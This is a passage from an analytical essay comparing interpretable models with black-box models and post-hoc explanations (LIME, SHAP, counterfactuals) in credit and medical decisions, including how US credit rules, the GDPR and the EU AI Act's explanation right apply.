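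The advantage of foundation models is also uneven. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* reports an average score of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, on 49 classification datasets. But *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports 0.792 for TabPFN-3 and 0.819 for XGBoost on MIMIC, a collection of hospital records. In the credit benchmark, TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers best but underestimated the average default rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average. Logistic regression had almost no such bias. A bank that knew about TabPFN-3's bias could correct it by recalibrating the scores.

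These networks are also harder to explain. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) finds some readable structure in the network's internal activity but describes current understanding as very limited. Baesens and colleagues raise a problem that ordinary black boxes don't have. An attribution may reflect the lender's own records or a pattern the network learned years earlier from other tables, and the applicant has reason to care which of the two it is.

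### What readability buys

An EBM with 37 features and a set of interactions is much more complex than a three-rule list, and Rudin herself cites the finding that people can handle about seven items at once. Haufe and colleagues note that additive models of this kind, like linear models, can give weight to suppressor variables, so a reader can misunderstand even a curve that describes the model exactly.

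Still, the curves are the model, and post-hoc methods only estimate them. Bin Tareaf and colleagues used KernelSHAP and LIME to explain the EBM, then compared the resulting feature rankings with the EBM's own. The rank correlation for KernelSHAP was 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME's stayed at about 0.63 regardless of sample count, and about six of its top ten features were in the EBM's top ten. Some of this gap may come from different definitions of importance, but a doctor who saw only LIME's list could not know that.

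Developers can also edit a readable model. At a single screening threshold, the EBM detected 75.4% of women's heart attacks and 89.0% of men's. Deleting the terms that involve sex closed only part of this gap, because other features carry some of the same information. Deleting them and then adjusting the model's starting score for each sex cut the gap from an average of 12.8 points to 1.0. Setting a separate threshold for each sex narrowed the gap about as much, and also worked for XGBoost, so the advantage of editing was that the repair was easier to inspect.

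### Who has to prove what

Rudin proposes barring black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter rule that requires deployers to prove that no interpretable model with similar accuracy exists, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely qualify.

The stricter version is nearly impossible to meet, because no developer can search every interpretable model, including those not yet invented. Much also depends on how "similar" is defined. Bin Tareaf and colleagues treated AUC differences of up to 0.005 as negligible, and a regulator who did the same would rule out every black box they tested. A lender who had tried only logistic regression could cite the credit benchmark to claim an exemption.

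Rudin also offers a weaker proposal, which seems more workable. Anyone who introduces a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. A regulator can check such a report and would easily see if the lender had hardly tried interpretable methods.

### Images, text and partial explanations

The strongest reply to Rudin is that much high-stakes data doesn't come in tables. She accepts that deep networks have large advantages on images, but argues that developers can build some interpretability into them without losing accuracy. One design compares parts of a new image with stored patches from training images, so a user can see which patches the network matched. But the network computes similarity from its internal numbers, and Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that slight changes to an image can make such a network match part of it to a stored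 patch that looks nothing like it to a person. For free text, no readable model comes close to a large language model on most tasks. So a hospital that wants software to analyze X-rays or discharge notes will usually have to choose between a black box with explanations, a black box without them, and no software.

Rudin's criticism of heat maps, the usual explanations for images, still applies. They show which parts of an image a network used but not how it used them. In one of her figures, the heat map of the evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky looks almost identical to the map of the evidence that it shows a transverse flute.

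But an incomplete explanation can still expose a fault. Rudin describes a network that picked up on the word "portable" in chest X-rays, which identified the equipment rather than anything about the patient's lungs. She concedes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed this. LIME's explanations similarly helped students notice that a classifier was using snow in the background to identify wolves.

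In this role an explanation doesn't have to be faithful everywhere. It only has to raise a suspicion that someone can test, for instance by covering the word and querying the network again. An explanation that looks reasonable proves much less, because the fault may lie in something it left out. Post-hoc methods therefore suit developers looking for faults better than lenders defending a refusal. Practice seems to reflect this. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites a 2020 survey in which organisations often used explanations only for internal troubleshooting.

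### Validation instead of reasons

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) accept many of Rudin's criticisms but draw a different conclusion. In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, they argue that explanations can help developers examine a model but can't justify a decision about one patient. Clinicians who see part of a lung highlighted, for example, tend to assume the model found what they would have looked for there. They recommend thorough validation instead, including tests at other hospitals. Doctors have likewise prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works, because trials have shown it is safe and effective.

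The trials with clinicians support the first half of this argument, since highlighted X-rays did little to protect them from biased models. The second half depends on how good the validation is. In the heart-attack study, all ten models initially reached an AUC of about 0.89 on records held back from training, in line with earlier published work. But people often get two of the features the models used, a chest scan and an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, because doctors have already found heart trouble. These features are therefore of little use for screening people with undetected heart trouble. Without them, every model's AUC fell by about 0.05, roughly ten times the difference between the best and worst models.

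Testing on held-back records could not have revealed this problem, because those records contained the same two features. Even a rough attribution might have revealed it, since anyone who read a list of the model's main features would probably have asked why a heart diagnosis was among them.

The comparison with drugs has another weakness. A tablet is the same in every hospital, but a model's inputs depend on local equipment and record-keeping, and its developer may retrain it. Validation therefore has to be repeated in each new setting, and few hospitals have the staff for that.

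*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* responds to critics by arguing that explanations can help clinicians understand how a model behaves, work more accurately with it and justify their decisions, even if they don't reproduce the model's reasoning. So far, little evidence supports the claim about accuracy. The claim about justification is also questionable, because a doctor who gives a patient the wrong reason for a decision hasn't justified it.

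### What the law requires

A lender has duties to individual applicants even when its model is well validated. Under American credit rules, the lender must include every principal reason in a refusal notice, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. The official commentary gives two sample methods for selecting the reasons and accepts any other method that produces substantially similar results.

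SHAP matches one of the sample methods when the model is a scorecard that adds up points. In that case, a factor's Shapley value under independent replacement is the applicant's points for that factor minus the average applicant's, which is the same comparison the sample method makes. For a model with interactions, the lender would have to show that the results are still similar.

The choice of replacement values can also spoil the explanation. If the lender replaces both features with a fixed "no", an applicant with neither a high income nor low debt is identical to the baseline, so both Shapley values are zero and the lender has no reasons to give for the refusal. If it draws the replacement values independently from past applicants, income gets a Shapley value of −0.25 and debt gets −0.12, and the notice can list both. Conditional replacement can attribute the refusal to a factor that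 the model never scored, which the rules don't allow.

LIME is riskier than a counterfactual explanation because the coefficient it gives a factor can vanish or change sign when the kernel width changes. A counterfactual is true of the model, but it may mention only one factor when changing either of two would have brought approval.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant, fully automated decisions. Rudin complained in 2018 that it was unclear whether such an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful. The EU court's 2025 ruling in Dun & Bradstreet (C-203/22) settled part of this by requiring a description of the procedure "actually applied". If a company objects that this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the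 interests on both sides.

A LIME surrogate is hard to present as the procedure "actually applied", because the lender never used it to make decisions. SHAP values come from the real model, but a list of numbers alone hardly describes a procedure in terms an applicant can understand. A counterfactual comes closest to what the court suggested, but it covers only one route to approval. A lender would therefore be safer giving a plain description of the data and how the model uses them, plus several counterfactuals that it has checked by querying the model.

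Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. Someone who believes that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide one, so it matters most when a person makes the final decision with a model's help. An attribution or counterfactual can't satisfy this right alone, because neither shows whether a loan officer followed the model's score, overruled it or never looked at it.

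| Rule | LIME | SHAP | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit notices | doubtful, may omit or reverse a factor | plausible with a suitable baseline | may omit a principal reason |
| GDPR | doubtful, describes a substitute | partial, needs a description in words | partial, closest to the court's suggestion |
| AI Act, Article 86 | partial at best | partial, silent on the system's role | partial, silent on the system's role |

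These are readings of the wording, and courts may take a different view.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 and postponed many of its duties for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and was to enter into force three days later. The delay covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, according to recital 40 of the adopted text (Council of the EU, 2026). These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as credit, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products.

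The right to an explanation is in Article 86, which is in a different chapter. The amendment changes Articles 77 and 95 but nothing between them, and the act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026. Going by the text, the right therefore already applies.

The right to an explanation may be hard to use in practice, because Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III don't apply until December 2027. Section 1 includes Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, so a lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before then. Section 3 includes the duty to tell people that such a system is involved in a decision about them, so many applicants won't know they have anything to ask about. Section 2 includes the supplier's duty to make the output interpretable for the lender, so a lender that buys its model could owe applicants an explanation 16 months before its supplier has to provide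 the means to give one. The act also has a grace period for systems already on the market, which lasts as long as their design doesn't change significantly and may give lenders with older models a further defence.

### Who chooses the explanation

All these rules leave the explanation to the party with the most to lose from it. Rudin sees a similar conflict of interest in the sale of black-box models. A prisoner may serve extra years because of a typing error in a complicated score, while the company that sold the score loses nothing. The company also has a reason to keep the model complicated, since it could hardly charge for three rules that anyone can copy. Companies reply that secrecy stops people from gaming the score. Rudin answers that in a well-designed credit scoring system, people could raise their scores only by becoming more creditworthy. That holds only if the features in the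 score cause repayment, and many features that are useful for predicting repayment don't cause it.

Haufe and colleagues warn that when explanation methods disagree, a company can pick whichever answer suits it. A company can do the same with the settings of a single method. Suppose a lender wants to avoid mentioning a certain factor, and each variant of SHAP or LIME has a 20% chance of leaving it out of the top reasons. If the variants were independent, a lender that tried ten of them would find at least one suitable explanation 89% of the time, and none of the ten would need to contain a false number. The lender could also retrain its model with a new random seed, which Caraker and colleagues argue can change the main reason in a refusal notice when features are correlated. Developers can also build models that hide their bias from explainers such as SHAP and LIME.

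An interpretable model narrows these choices but doesn't remove them. The lender with three equally readable rules could deploy the one whose reasons sound best, and a lender with a 37-feature EBM still decides which four factors go in the letter. Regulators could require lenders to commit to an explanation method, baseline and settings before anyone applies, and to keep every version of the model that made a decision. They could also give an independent auditor query access to the model, so that the lender's explanation isn't the only one available.
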